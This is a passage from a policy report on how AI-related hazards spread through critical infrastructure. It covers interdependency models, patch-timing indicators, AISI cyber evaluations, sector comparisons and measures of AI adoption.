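The largest problem is that analysts seldom know the numbers in *A*. Haimes's team used US Commerce Department economic data, according to the University of Virginia's *The Interdependence of Infrastructures has Big Implications*. Data on what industries buy from one another exist for the whole economy, but spending can be a poor guide to dependence on AI. A hospital might pay its laundry ten times as much as its AI supplier, yet manage a day without the laundry much more easily. A utility could also start relying on AI after a single software update, long before economic statistics showed any change.

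The data needed also grows quickly. A table of dependencies among CISA's 55 critical functions would have 2,970 entries, excluding each function's dependence on itself. A table for the 3,319 smaller activities behind those functions would have about 11 million.

Analysts could ask experts for the entries, but experts find indirect dependence hard to judge, according to *Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, 2025). A survey might therefore work better if it asked banks only about their own suppliers and analysts used the equation to calculate the indirect effects.

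The model can still be useful with rough numbers if analysts try a range of them. In the example, finance loses 8.8% at one end of the range and 12% at the other, but in both cases most of its loss comes directly from AI and cloud services. A regulator could act on that without knowing the power companies' exact dependence.

### What simulations add

A later version of the model adds time. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues give its equation, which can be written as:

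*q*(*t* + 1) = *q*(*t*) + *K*[*Aq*(*t*) + *c*(*t*) − *q*(*t*)]

Here *t* is the time step, such as a day, and *K* is a table of how quickly each infrastructure recovers. In each step, a sector moves part of the way from its current loss towards the loss given by the basic equation.

Clavijo Mesa and colleagues illustrate this with two infrastructures that typically need 14 and 21 days to restore service. A complete failure of the slower one removes 60% of the faster one's service, and a complete failure of the faster one removes 30% of the slower one's. An event that directly disables 80% of the slower one leaves it 98% inoperable and the faster one 59% inoperable. If the event then ends, the slower one improves to about 80% inoperable after a day, while the faster one stays at 59% because the slower one's outage disrupts its service as quickly as it recovers. A hospital in the faster one's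 position might look badly managed when it is waiting for a supplier to recover.

Simulations can also let one network's dependence on another change with the size of the failure. A telephone network with backup power may cope with a small power shortage but not a complete blackout, so one fixed number cannot describe its dependence on power. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues represent the parts of each network and their connections, then simulate many possible failures to estimate how much a second network loses at each level of failure in the first. They applied this method to linked power and water networks with five operating states each. Unlike a model with one number per sector, it can also identify the individual parts whose failure would do the most damage.

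Rinaldi (2003) argued in *Modeling and simulating critical infrastructures and their interdependencies* that models of linked infrastructures can reveal much about how they behave under stress or attack. According to an account published by the American Statistical Association, earlier software simulated individual kinds of infrastructure well, but analysts often improvised the links between kinds. Los Alamos National Laboratory therefore developed several software packages for linked infrastructures.

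But more detailed software doesn't solve the data problem for AI. Engineers know how water pressure falls when a pump stops, but nobody knows as much about how a control room performs when its AI assistant stops working. Someone would have to measure that in drills before a simulation could include it realistically.

### AI and infrastructure depend on each other

Real infrastructure has a loop similar to the one between power and AI in the example. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a December paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, transport safety and communications networks. AI in turn needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications.

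Pendleton and colleagues compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, creating cyber threats they still struggle with. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene. In the model, this would increase dependence on AI and slow recovery. The researchers want operators and governments to build in protections now, before changes become too expensive.

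The comparison with the internet is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't show how dependent each sector already is on AI. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) cites a figure that 60% of American infrastructure operators have adopted AI. That figure measures use, not dependence, and grid authorities still have little information about AI in control rooms.

What AI depends on is better documented. In HSToday's *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky, who once led CISA's National Risk Management Center, lists five sectors that must all work for AI models to run: information technology, critical manufacturing, energy, telecommunications and water. He adds that companies not traditionally considered critical infrastructure have become important, including the chip designer Nvidia, the data-centre company Equinix and the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric.

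Water may be one of the weaker links between sectors. The American Security Project says a medium-sized data centre uses about 110 million gallons a year for cooling (about 300,000 a day), and larger ones use up to 5 million gallons a day. Most water systems that serve the main data-centre clusters are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with few IT staff. If one of them failed and a data centre overheated, banks and hospitals in other states that depend on it could lose services. The American Security Project found little research on the security of these water systems.

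Data centres are also vulnerable to physical attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. Johnson reports that drone attacks on Amazon's data centres and on the Russian retailer Wildberries disrupted critical internet services.

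### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, several American services failed within a few weeks. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) lists an hours-long nationwide halt to flights, a days-long outage of core Microsoft services, and failures at Apple Pay, United Airlines and several banks. The National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal communications network. Officials said that a coordinated cyber attack was not to blame, and Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98% certain that it was not.

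AI may have caused some of these outages indirectly. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that advanced models are finding software flaws so quickly that staff rush to fix them before attackers can use them, and some of the fixes break other things. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly handled fixes to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

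The evidence for this explanation is fairly strong for Bank of America, disputed for JPMorgan and the NSA, and weak for the grounded flights. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) objected that the original report relied on three anonymous sources and that official explanations from the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it. But six days later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed real-time AI security fixes for recent banking problems (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

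Where it is correct, sectors could also fail together in a way that a table of dependencies or a list of AI suppliers would not capture. A bank and a government agency could fail in the same week because both were hurrying to repair old software, even if they shared no supplier. The Bank of England had warned in July that a constant stream of repairs could itself cause outages.

Forlini's interviewees disagreed about what this means. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, called it a failure of implementation, because the person who approves a fix may not see which other systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considered it a necessary phase, like closing a bridge to repair a crack, and hoped the number of fixes would peak and then fall. If he is right, such outages should become less common, although dependence on AI may keep growing.

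Public accounts of the November outages give some durations but few details about how many payments failed or which other sectors suffered. An earlier failure, which AI didn't cause, was easier to measure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Although these were less than 1% of all Windows computers, they did work that airlines, hospitals and banks depended on, and all three had trouble on the same day.

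The best measurements of effects on customers still come from single sectors, such as the survey of hospitals after the Change Healthcare attack and the study of share trading during ChatGPT outages. Neither measured how a loss in one sector became a loss in another, which is the input for the inoperability model. Investigators could collect this data after future outages. If a region lost 20% of its cloud services for a day and its banks processed 8% fewer payments than usual, the ratio would suggest that the banks' dependence on cloud services is about 0.4. Investigators would still have to check whether some of the loss in payments came from a power shortage or problems at other companies.

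### Mapping which services depend on which

The Fragile Foundations Sprint is meant to produce some of the missing information. One working group is to list the critical functions whose disruption would do the most harm, map which functions depend on one another, and trace the second- and third-order effects. Another is to make an initial inventory of the suppliers that several critical functions depend on most. The Institute for Security and Technology will publish the findings after the sprint ends on 10 December 2026.

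The map of functions would show which entries in the inoperability model's *A* are above zero, but not how large they are. Knowing which entries are above zero could be enough to reveal loops like the one between power and AI. The inventory of suppliers would help with a separate problem, which is that sectors can fail together without depending on each other.

The sprint's starting list of functions includes rail, pipelines and internet access but leaves out payments and cloud computing, which makes sense for a project about immediate danger to life. However, Change Healthcare mainly handled bills and insurance checks, and its failure affected patient care at most of the hospitals surveyed. The organisers say they may revise the list, and payments would be a good addition.

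Another working group is considering a "Day Without Internet" drill for small operators, in which staff would run their services manually. If a water company could deliver only 70% of its normal supply during the drill, its dependence on internet services would be about 0.3 for an outage of that length. A similar drill without AI tools would give an estimate of the company's dependence on AI, which can't be obtained from economic statistics.

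### Should AI become a critical sector?

ARI's proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector would have CISA manage the sector's cyber threats. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote ARI's report, told Johnson that CISA already manages eight sectors and can coordinate across departments, as it would need to because AI affects so many of them. Designation would give AI companies access to federal help, often free, including incident response, security software and threat information.

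The American Security Project supports a narrower version that would make AI data centres the 17th sector. It argues that data centres fall under several sectors and agencies, so no single agency is responsible for studying new risks to them or leading the response to an attack. ARI would also include the models themselves, chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. The difference matters because a faulty model update could disrupt several sectors even if every data centre was working normally.

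Matt Hayden, the former homeland security official, said that the space and cloud computing industries have made similar cases for designation, and predicted that agencies would fight over who leads on AI security. CISA's position already looks uncertain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, reported in November that the White House had left the agency out of its new AI task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

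Some critics object to designation itself. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) cites sources who say it would largely serve to increase surveillance of people who criticise AI. Boguslaw writes that industry groups want a designation that would let AI companies and federal law enforcement share more information about American citizens.

This concern is a prediction about how agencies would use the designation, and the government has not yet written the designation's terms. But it is a good reason to limit what those terms allow. To work out how an AI failure might spread, an agency needs to know which operators use which suppliers, for what, and how long they can manage without them, but it doesn't need information about protesters.

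## What does each method show when both examine the same hazard?

A shared list of hazards and a close study of one sector can lead to different priorities for the same hazard. AI that finds software flaws faster than operators can fix them is on every major list in some form, and a cross-sector analysis quickly yields a usable measure of it. But that measure ranks sectors badly because it leaves out how each sector keeps operating when its computers fail. The mass disconnection of data centres in Virginia is on none of the lists, and grid engineers learned of it from their own instruments.

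### How fast AI is getting better at finding flaws

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level cyber tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI thinks the attack would take a person about 20 hours. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a simulation involving operational technology that the earlier version had failed to complete.

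AISI tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for this length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The length would multiply by about 2.8 each year at the slower rate and by about 5.9 at the faster rate. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. AISI can't tell by how much, because both models solved nearly all of its longest tasks, and only six of those tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

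The simulated networks had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are therefore more worrying for a small utility with nobody watching its network, and they don't show that a model could break into a well-defended bank.

Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, mostly large technology companies, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. In a letter to Parliament as governor of the Bank of England, Bailey (2026) noted that by 22 May Anthropic had used the model to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software alone.

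This head start was probably short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If the same gap applied to Mythos, a comparable model would become available for anyone to download between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models can match a jump as large as April's.

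Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in May to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates to fix newly discovered flaws. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the agency advised updating internet-facing systems first, automating updates where possible, and accepting that some old technology may no longer be worth keeping. In June, CISA gave federal civilian agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. Earlier deadlines were about two weeks, according to the software company Automox.

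### One hazard and one indicator

A cross-sector analyst can describe all of this as one hazard, in which attackers start using a flaw before operators have fixed it. The analyst can then use one indicator, the time operators take to fix flaws that attackers are known to use. CISA keeps a public list of such flaws, so banks, hospitals and power companies can all measure their fix times against the same list.

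Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that the median time to fix a listed flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of listed flaws that organisations fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the data cover more than 13,000 organisations, and that the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11.

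Together, the number of flaws and the time each takes to fix give a rough estimate of how many are open at any moment:

open flaws ≈ flaws per year × days to fix ÷ 365

- 2024: 11 × 32 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.0
- 2025: 16 × 43 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.9

The typical organisation's exposure thus nearly doubled, although each of the two inputs rose by less than half. The true numbers are higher, since the formula treats medians as averages and ignores flaws that nobody fixes. If AI tripled the number of flaws and repair times stayed the same, about 5.7 flaws would be open at once. To get back to one open flaw, the organisation would have to fix each flaw in about eight days.

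Verizon's data end in late 2025, before Mythos. They show that operators were already falling behind, but not how much AI has added since.

The indicator also depends heavily on what is counted. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) writes that the median time from detecting a listed flaw to closing it held steady at nine days. Abbasi works for Qualys, the security company that supplied Verizon with much of the data. The figures probably differ because Qualys counts each affected machine, while Verizon counts a flaw as closed only when an organisation has fixed it everywhere. A company with the same flaw on 100 machines might fix half of them in nine days and the last one after 43.

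Looking only at the share of cases still open can also mislead a regulator, because the share can fall while the number of open cases rises. In Qualys's data, the number of cases still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million over four years, perhaps partly because Qualys was scanning more machines. The total number of cases grew even faster, so the share still open fell from about 45% to 35%.

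Attackers' speed is even harder to estimate. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, cites an average of 23 days between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in 2025, and 20 hours by April 2026. That drop may be exaggerated, because flaws disclosed in early 2026 and first used months later couldn't yet be in the data. Rapid7 (2026) found a smaller decline in the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list, from 8.5 days to 5.0.

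Attackers never use most flaws. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) counted 2,203 industrial flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, and confirmed attacks had used only 29 of them. Someone has to notice an attack to confirm it, so 29 is a minimum. Even so, an operator with limited staff gains more from fixing listed flaws quickly than from trying to fix everything.

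The indicator can't reliably rank sectors. Check Point's *The 2026 Exposure Gap Report* (2026) found that utilities were the fastest sector to deal with critical problems, taking a median of 12.6 hours. An earlier study by the software company Black Duck found that they were the slowest, taking an average of 876 days to deal with critical flaws at medium-sized sites, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability management complexity is leaving enterprises at serious risk*. The two companies studied different customers and different kinds of problem, and neither figure measures how long a substation's control equipment stays unpatched.

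Health care's position also depends on which statistic is used. Sutherland (2025), in *Healthcare Resolves Less Than Two-Thirds of “Serious” Security Findings*, reports a study by Cobalt, a company that tests its clients' security. Health-care organisations took a median of 58 days to fix a serious problem, but the half-life, the time until half of all such problems are fixed, was 244 days. The median covers only the problems that were fixed, and the organisations fixed only 57.4% of all serious problems.

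### The same hazard in three sectors

A sector-specific analyst asks what a payment system, a power grid or a hospital needs in order to keep working, and then what an unfixed flaw could do to it.

| | Finance | Power | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is exposed | Payment, trading and customer systems, many of which rely on the same suppliers | Office networks, and the control equipment in power stations and substations | Patient records, scanners, drug cabinets and the older software inside some of them |
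| How soon it can be patched | As soon as the bank has tested the fix, since a rushed one can stop payments | Office computers quickly; control equipment often only at the next planned shutdown | Often after weeks or months, because wards can't easily spare the equipment |
| What works without it | Very little by hand, though a stand-in system could provide a minimum service | Much of the equipment, if enough staff know how to run it manually | Paper charts and telephones, usually for hours or days |
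| Who is harmed | Customers who can't pay or get their wages, then the businesses they owe | Everyone in the area, including hospitals and waterworks | Patients, starting with those in emergency care |
| What to measure | Time to restore a minimum service; critical services per shared supplier | Unpatched equipment that outsiders can reach; hours of safe manual operation | Hours each department can work safely without its systems; age of unfixed flaws |

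In finance, patching is part of the hazard because fixes can cause outages. Check Point's financial customers each dealt with an average of 10,155 security problems a month, though not all needed a software patch. If one fix in 10,000 stopped an important service, such a firm would have about one outage a month, or about three if AI tripled the number of fixes. The shared indicator would still look excellent, because the firm would be fixing everything on time.

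The Bank of England is therefore also considering how firms recover. In his letter, Bailey mentions rebuilding systems from nothing in an isolated environment, and keeping a "stand-in facility" that could deliver a minimum service. He points out that banks depend on the resilience of energy and telecoms companies, which the Bank doesn't supervise.

The attackers also differ. In Verizon's data, money was a motive in 98% of breaches in finance and 99% in health care, while espionage was a motive in 71% of breaches at utilities. Criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves, whereas spies may stay hidden for years. A lack of disruption is therefore weaker evidence of security at a power company than at a hospital. But Verizon counts only breaches in which someone obtained data, so its figures are only a rough guide to who might try to cut off the power.

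### Old equipment and operators without security staff

Patching the computer that controls a turbine may mean stopping the turbine, not just restarting the computer. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations by TXOne Networks, which sells security products for industrial equipment. Only 15% patched their operational technology monthly or more often. Nearly half named a shortage of staff or expertise as a main obstacle, and nearly half named fear of downtime.

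Operators who can't patch their equipment need another way to protect it, but they usually haven't been given one. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) covers almost 1,400 flaws on CISA's list. The researchers estimated that about 65% could plausibly occur in places that use operational technology, mainly because control rooms run ordinary software such as Windows and web browsers. Manufacturers had published a specific alternative to patching for only 13% of the flaws on the list. The researchers proposed 252 protective measures for 198 of the flaws, most often separating the vulnerable equipment from other networks. They rated many of the measures as highly effective but had not yet tested them on a range of real equipment.

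Flaws in industrial products are no easier to handle. Dragos' *Launched*, an announcement of the industrial security company's annual review, reports that 25% of the advisories Dragos examined offered no patch or other remedy. Dragos' *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* (2026) found a median of 24 days between a flaw's disclosure and the public release of an exploit. An operator who patches quarterly will often install a patch weeks after the exploit is public.

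Small operators have the same equipment as large ones but far fewer people. HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, by a former CISA employee, says that Anthropic's access programme left out the organisations that would gain most from AI defences, namely small water utilities, rural electric cooperatives and regional hospitals. According to IAPS, the programme also seemed to exclude the big makers of industrial equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell. A small water company can't run a model like Mythos itself, so it depends on those manufacturers to find flaws in the equipment before attackers do. The Institute for Security and Technology calls such operators "cyber-poor" and doubts that they will ever deploy AI-powered defences.

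These differences can reverse a ranking. WaterISAC's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a notice from the water industry's security information service, relays the view that power, telecoms and finance are the most exposed sectors. It also warns separately about old operational technology in sectors such as water. The following example uses invented numbers, and a "flaw-day" is one serious flaw left unfixed for one day.

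| Operator | Serious flaws a year | Average days to fix | Flaw-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 400 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Regional hospital | 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
| Rural electric cooperative | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |

The bank has by far the most flaws, but attackers have the most time to exploit the cooperative's. Suppose eight of the cooperative's ten flaws are in equipment that it then disconnects from the internet. Outsiders can now reach only the other two, which account for 600 flaw-days, so the cooperative becomes the least exposed of the three. Its average time to fix a flaw is still 300 days, so a regulator who watched only the shared indicator would see no change.

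Even the corrected order doesn't determine who should get help first. A failure at the bank might affect millions of people, while a failure at the cooperative might affect a few thousand. But those few thousand might lose heating in winter, and most of the bank's customers could wait a day for service to return.

### Would a taxonomy have led anyone to the data centres?

The loss of 1,500 megawatts in Virginia in July 2024 is a good test of the lists because it was a real hazard to infrastructure that AI was making larger. The table gives the closest category in each major scheme.

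| Scheme | Nearest category | Would it have led an analyst there? |
|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues' 13 systemic risks | Harm to the environment or economy | No. Both are too broad to suggest a fault on a power line |
| MIT's 24 subdomains | Environmental harm | Probably not. It raises the question of how much power AI uses, not how suddenly it can stop |
| EU code's four named risks | None | No |
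| CISA's three categories | Failures in AI design and implementation | No. No AI system malfunctioned |
| CSIRO's five mechanisms | Cross-system propagation | Possibly, if the analyst thought of a data centre as a place where a failure could start |
| Wisakanto and colleagues' probabilistic method | Working backwards from the damage | Possibly, if the assessor began with a blackout, but the method examines one AI system at a time |

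All these schemes focus on what an AI system does or what people do with it, but the cause in Virginia lay in the data centres' backup power supplies. The EU's recital on critical infrastructure mentions disruptions of critical sectors but doesn't suggest this cause.

Defenders of the taxonomies can fairly argue that this isn't an AI hazard, and that a list of everything connected with data centres would be too long to use. That is a good defence of a catalogue meant for companies that build models, but a weaker one if the reader is a government that wants to know how AI could disrupt the power supply.

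The grid authorities didn't foresee the problem either, but they were better placed to notice it, because grid companies continuously record demand, voltage and frequency, and they had to explain 1,500 missing megawatts. A sector tends to discover the hazards that its instruments record. Grid companies have no comparable instrument for bad advice from an AI assistant, which may be one reason why NERC didn't ask about their own use of AI when it questioned them in May 2026.

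### What each method costs

The cross-sector analysis of software flaws takes little work. CISA already publishes the list of flaws, and Verizon already gathers data from almost a hundred contributors, so a government analyst without sector expertise could assemble the shared indicator in a few days. The analysis misses the turbine that can't be stopped to install a fix, the rushed fix that halts payments, and the cooperative that protected itself by disconnecting.

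Those details take much longer to collect. Huff and colleagues needed eight analysts to review one list for one kind of equipment. At 15 minutes a flaw, one person would need almost nine working weeks to go through the list once. After an incident in which the faults lasted 82 seconds, NERC took six months to publish its review and 22 months to issue its most serious alert. The work also needs people who understand both the equipment and the software, and small operators rarely employ them.

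A study of one sector can also miss suppliers that the sector shares with others. Every sector's study could recommend faster patching without anyone checking whether those suppliers can produce that many sound fixes at once.

The best argument for the cross-sector method is that sectors facing the same hazard can share a response. According to S&P Global (2026), the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July 2026 that uses models such as Mythos to find flaws and tell government and industry which to fix first. A bank and a hospital that run the same operating system need the same patch, so having 16 sectors look for the flaw separately would waste effort.

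CISA's new directive shows how far such a response can go without sector-specific knowledge. Security Boulevard's *CISA to Require Federal Agencies to Patch Some Vulnerabilities Within 3 Days* (2026) lists the directive's four criteria: whether the flaw is exposed to the public internet, whether it is on CISA's list, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much control it would give them. None of these concerns what the system is for, so identical flaws in a booking page and a drug-dispensing system could get the same deadline.

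Those who favour studying one sector at a time can reply that their findings stay useful for longer. A list of dangerous flaws goes out of date within weeks, but knowing that a hospital's emergency department can work safely on paper for six hours is useful whether an AI-assisted attack, a bad patch or a storm takes down its computers. They can also argue that sectors could find shared suppliers by comparing their supplier lists, although that comparison would itself be cross-sector work.

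### Combining the methods

One hybrid method keeps the common categories and asks sector experts to fill them in. In its published example for the grid, NERC takes a generic risk such as "supply chain", explains what it would mean for power equipment, and adds a scenario in which compromised components fail during a July heatwave and outages spread across a region. An engineer can challenge this scenario, for instance by pointing out that operators would keep more reserve power available in such weather. Because the categories are shared, a government can still compare the grid's results with those from banks and hospitals.

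The weakness of this hybrid is that experts tend to answer only what the form asks, as American agencies did in 2024 when their template left out likelihood. It might help to add a blank row for the failure that most worries grid engineers and fits none of the headings. With such a row, someone in Texas might have mentioned large customers disconnecting from the grid after faults, which the state's grid operator had recorded since 2023. This is easy to say with hindsight, and a blank row will also attract many worries that lead nowhere.

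Another hybrid starts from a critical function and applies across sectors and hazards. Steffenson's *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* describes the approach used by Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab. Analysts identify the functions that must not fail, work out how equipment and people deliver them, and redesign the system so that no digital attack can cause the worst outcome. For example, a mechanical valve that opens when pressure gets too high still works even if an attacker controls every computer in the plant.

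This approach would probably have done well on both hazards. An analyst who studied the function of balancing electricity supply and demand would ask what could shift the balance by 1,500 megawatts in less than a second. The answer would include the largest power stations, lines and groups of customers, including data centres, whatever they were computing. For software flaws, the analyst would ask what has to keep working while a patch is late. This would lead to manual controls and separated networks. Bailey's stand-in facility applies much the same idea to payments.

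Analyzing functions also has drawbacks. It doesn't show whether attackers are getting faster, so someone still has to track AI capability and patching times. It requires detailed knowledge of the equipment, which many operators lack. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that too many industrial operators can't establish what went wrong after an incident, and that AI will make this harder. Lee has a commercial interest in this claim as the head of Dragos, which sells monitoring for such systems, but operators who can't explain past failures will struggle to map how new ones could happen.

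Steffenson argues that redesign is becoming more competitive as the cost of constant defence rises, but gives no figures. Any saving is likely to vary a lot, because a new waterworks can include manual controls from the start, while an old one might have to replace working equipment to get them.

For small operators, it may be more practical for someone else to do most of the analysis. The Institute for Security and Technology's volunteers plan to write jargon-free guidance, with a few critical questions for operators to ask their equipment vendors, contractors and insurers. Their draft advice includes "if you can’t protect it, disconnect it". A rural cooperative could do that without a security department, but staff would then have to drive out to check the disconnected substations, so it should first make sure it has enough people to do that in a storm.

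## What can be measured across all sectors at once?

A government can compare sectors without waiting for a detailed study of each by collecting four kinds of figures the same way in every sector: how well a society would cope with a shock, how widely organisations use AI, how many AI incidents become known, and what the newest models can do. These figures are fairly cheap to collect because nobody needs to know how a substation or an emergency department works, but each leaves out something an operator would want to know.

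| Indicator | What it counts | Who collects it, and how often | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to cope | National statistics such as hospital beds, security practices and emergency plans | Researchers, in a one-off trial on Australia | Whether a particular service could run without AI |
| Use | Businesses that say they use AI; tools that people download for AI agents | The US Census Bureau every two weeks; the UK's AI Security Institute in occasional studies | How much an organisation depends on AI |
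| Incidents | Publicly known failures and harms | The OECD and independent databases, continuously | Whatever nobody notices or reports |
| Model capability | Tasks that a model completes in tests | Government institutes and developers, often around a major release | The equipment and staff the model could affect |

### A society's capacity to cope

AI developers judge a model's risk mainly by testing the model. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, argue that such tests predict harm poorly on their own, because the damage also depends on the society in which people use the model. Their framework sorts indicators of that society's condition into three components:

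- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as poverty, weak public services and heavy reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** covers the means to respond and recover straight after a shock, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and cyber security specialists.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers policies that reduce the risk over years, such as security standards, training programmes and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

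"Vulnerability" is narrower here than in most disaster planning because it excludes an inability to recover quickly, which falls under coping capacity. It also includes reliance on digital services, which is closer to exposure. The team acknowledges that the first two components can overlap.

The approach comes from disaster research, which relies heavily on proxy indicators. Gandhi and colleagues drew on the OECD's guidelines for analysing resilience and on American reviews of how communities withstand natural disasters. Some of their data came from older indices, including the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries' readiness for epidemics, and the Global Cybersecurity Index, which the United Nations' telecommunications agency produces.

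The framework was tried on Australia, for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological attacks. Some of the results conflict. The UN agency's index places Australia in its top tier for cyber security, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Perhaps the index puts more weight on having a strategy than on carrying it out. About 30% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees had experienced a cyber incident, compared with an OECD average of about 20%, although businesses that look harder for incidents also find more.

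Other entries are weak proxies. The figure for cyber security specialists is Australia's 1.8 million users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and most of those users probably don't work in security. The entry for the national plan for chemical and biological incidents is a grade of B-minus against a NATO standard, apparently given by the AI model Claude.

The team didn't calculate an overall score and had no baseline for judging the individual scores. Australia has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people and the OECD average is 4.6, but nobody knows how many beds a country needs for an AI-related emergency. The trial did suggest improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better security practices in government.

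Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust a model's safeguards to each country's preparedness. This might work for harms confined to the user's country, but it would work badly for cyber attacks, because someone in a well-prepared country can use a model with weak safeguards to attack a hospital in a badly prepared one.

The framework could also be applied to a single sector, which would be more useful for infrastructure. A sector version would need new indicators, because none in the prototype measures how long a service can run without its AI supplier.

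### How the weights can decide the ranking

A composite index combines several scores into one number, and whoever builds it has to decide how much each score counts. Suppose two countries have these scores out of 100, where higher is better:

| | Background conditions | Coping capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 40 |
| Country B | 50 | 65 |

If *w* is the weight on coping capacity, each country's index is:

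index = (1 − *w*) × background conditions + *w* × coping capacity

| Weight on coping capacity | Country A | Country B | Better prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 57.5 | A |
| 60% | 56 | 59 | B |

The order reverses at a weight of about 55%, although nothing in either country has changed. The same could happen with two sectors. Banks might have more money and staff, while waterworks might have more equipment that people can run by hand. The weights would then determine which sector looked safer.

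The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. Some indices multiply the scores and take a root instead of adding them. With equal weights, that gives country A √(80 × 40), or 56.6, and country B √(50 × 65), or 57.0, so B comes first. Multiplying penalises a country more for one very low score. That probably suits infrastructure better, since good schools and hospitals don't make up for a lack of backup power.

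For floods, analysts can check which weights best predict the losses in past disasters. Gandhi and colleagues note that weighting is harder when there are few past shocks to learn from, as with advanced AI. A transparent index would therefore include the separate scores and the range of weights over which a ranking holds. A statement such as "A leads if coping capacity has a weight below 55%" is less convenient than a league table, but it shows a minister what the ranking depends on.

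### Counting the businesses that use AI

The US Census Bureau's biweekly survey is one of the most frequent official measures of AI use. Each round goes to about 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million, so each business receives it once every 12 weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 20,000 businesses answered each round in late 2025.

The share of U.S. firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the Census Bureau changed its survey question (Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*). The old question asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and the new one asks about AI in any business function. Much of the jump therefore reflects the new wording, and joining the two series would overstate growth. The share has kept rising under the new question. *Healthcare's AI use,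 every two weeks*, from the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that it had reached 24.6% by early October 2026, and 27.6% in health care and social assistance. In finance and insurance it was already 33.9% in May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Other surveys produce very different figures. For late 2025, Allen compared the Census Bureau's estimate that 18% of firms used AI with a survey in which 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and another in which 78% of workers had employers that used AI. These figures can all be right, because the 0.9% of American firms with at least 250 employees have 56% of the jobs.

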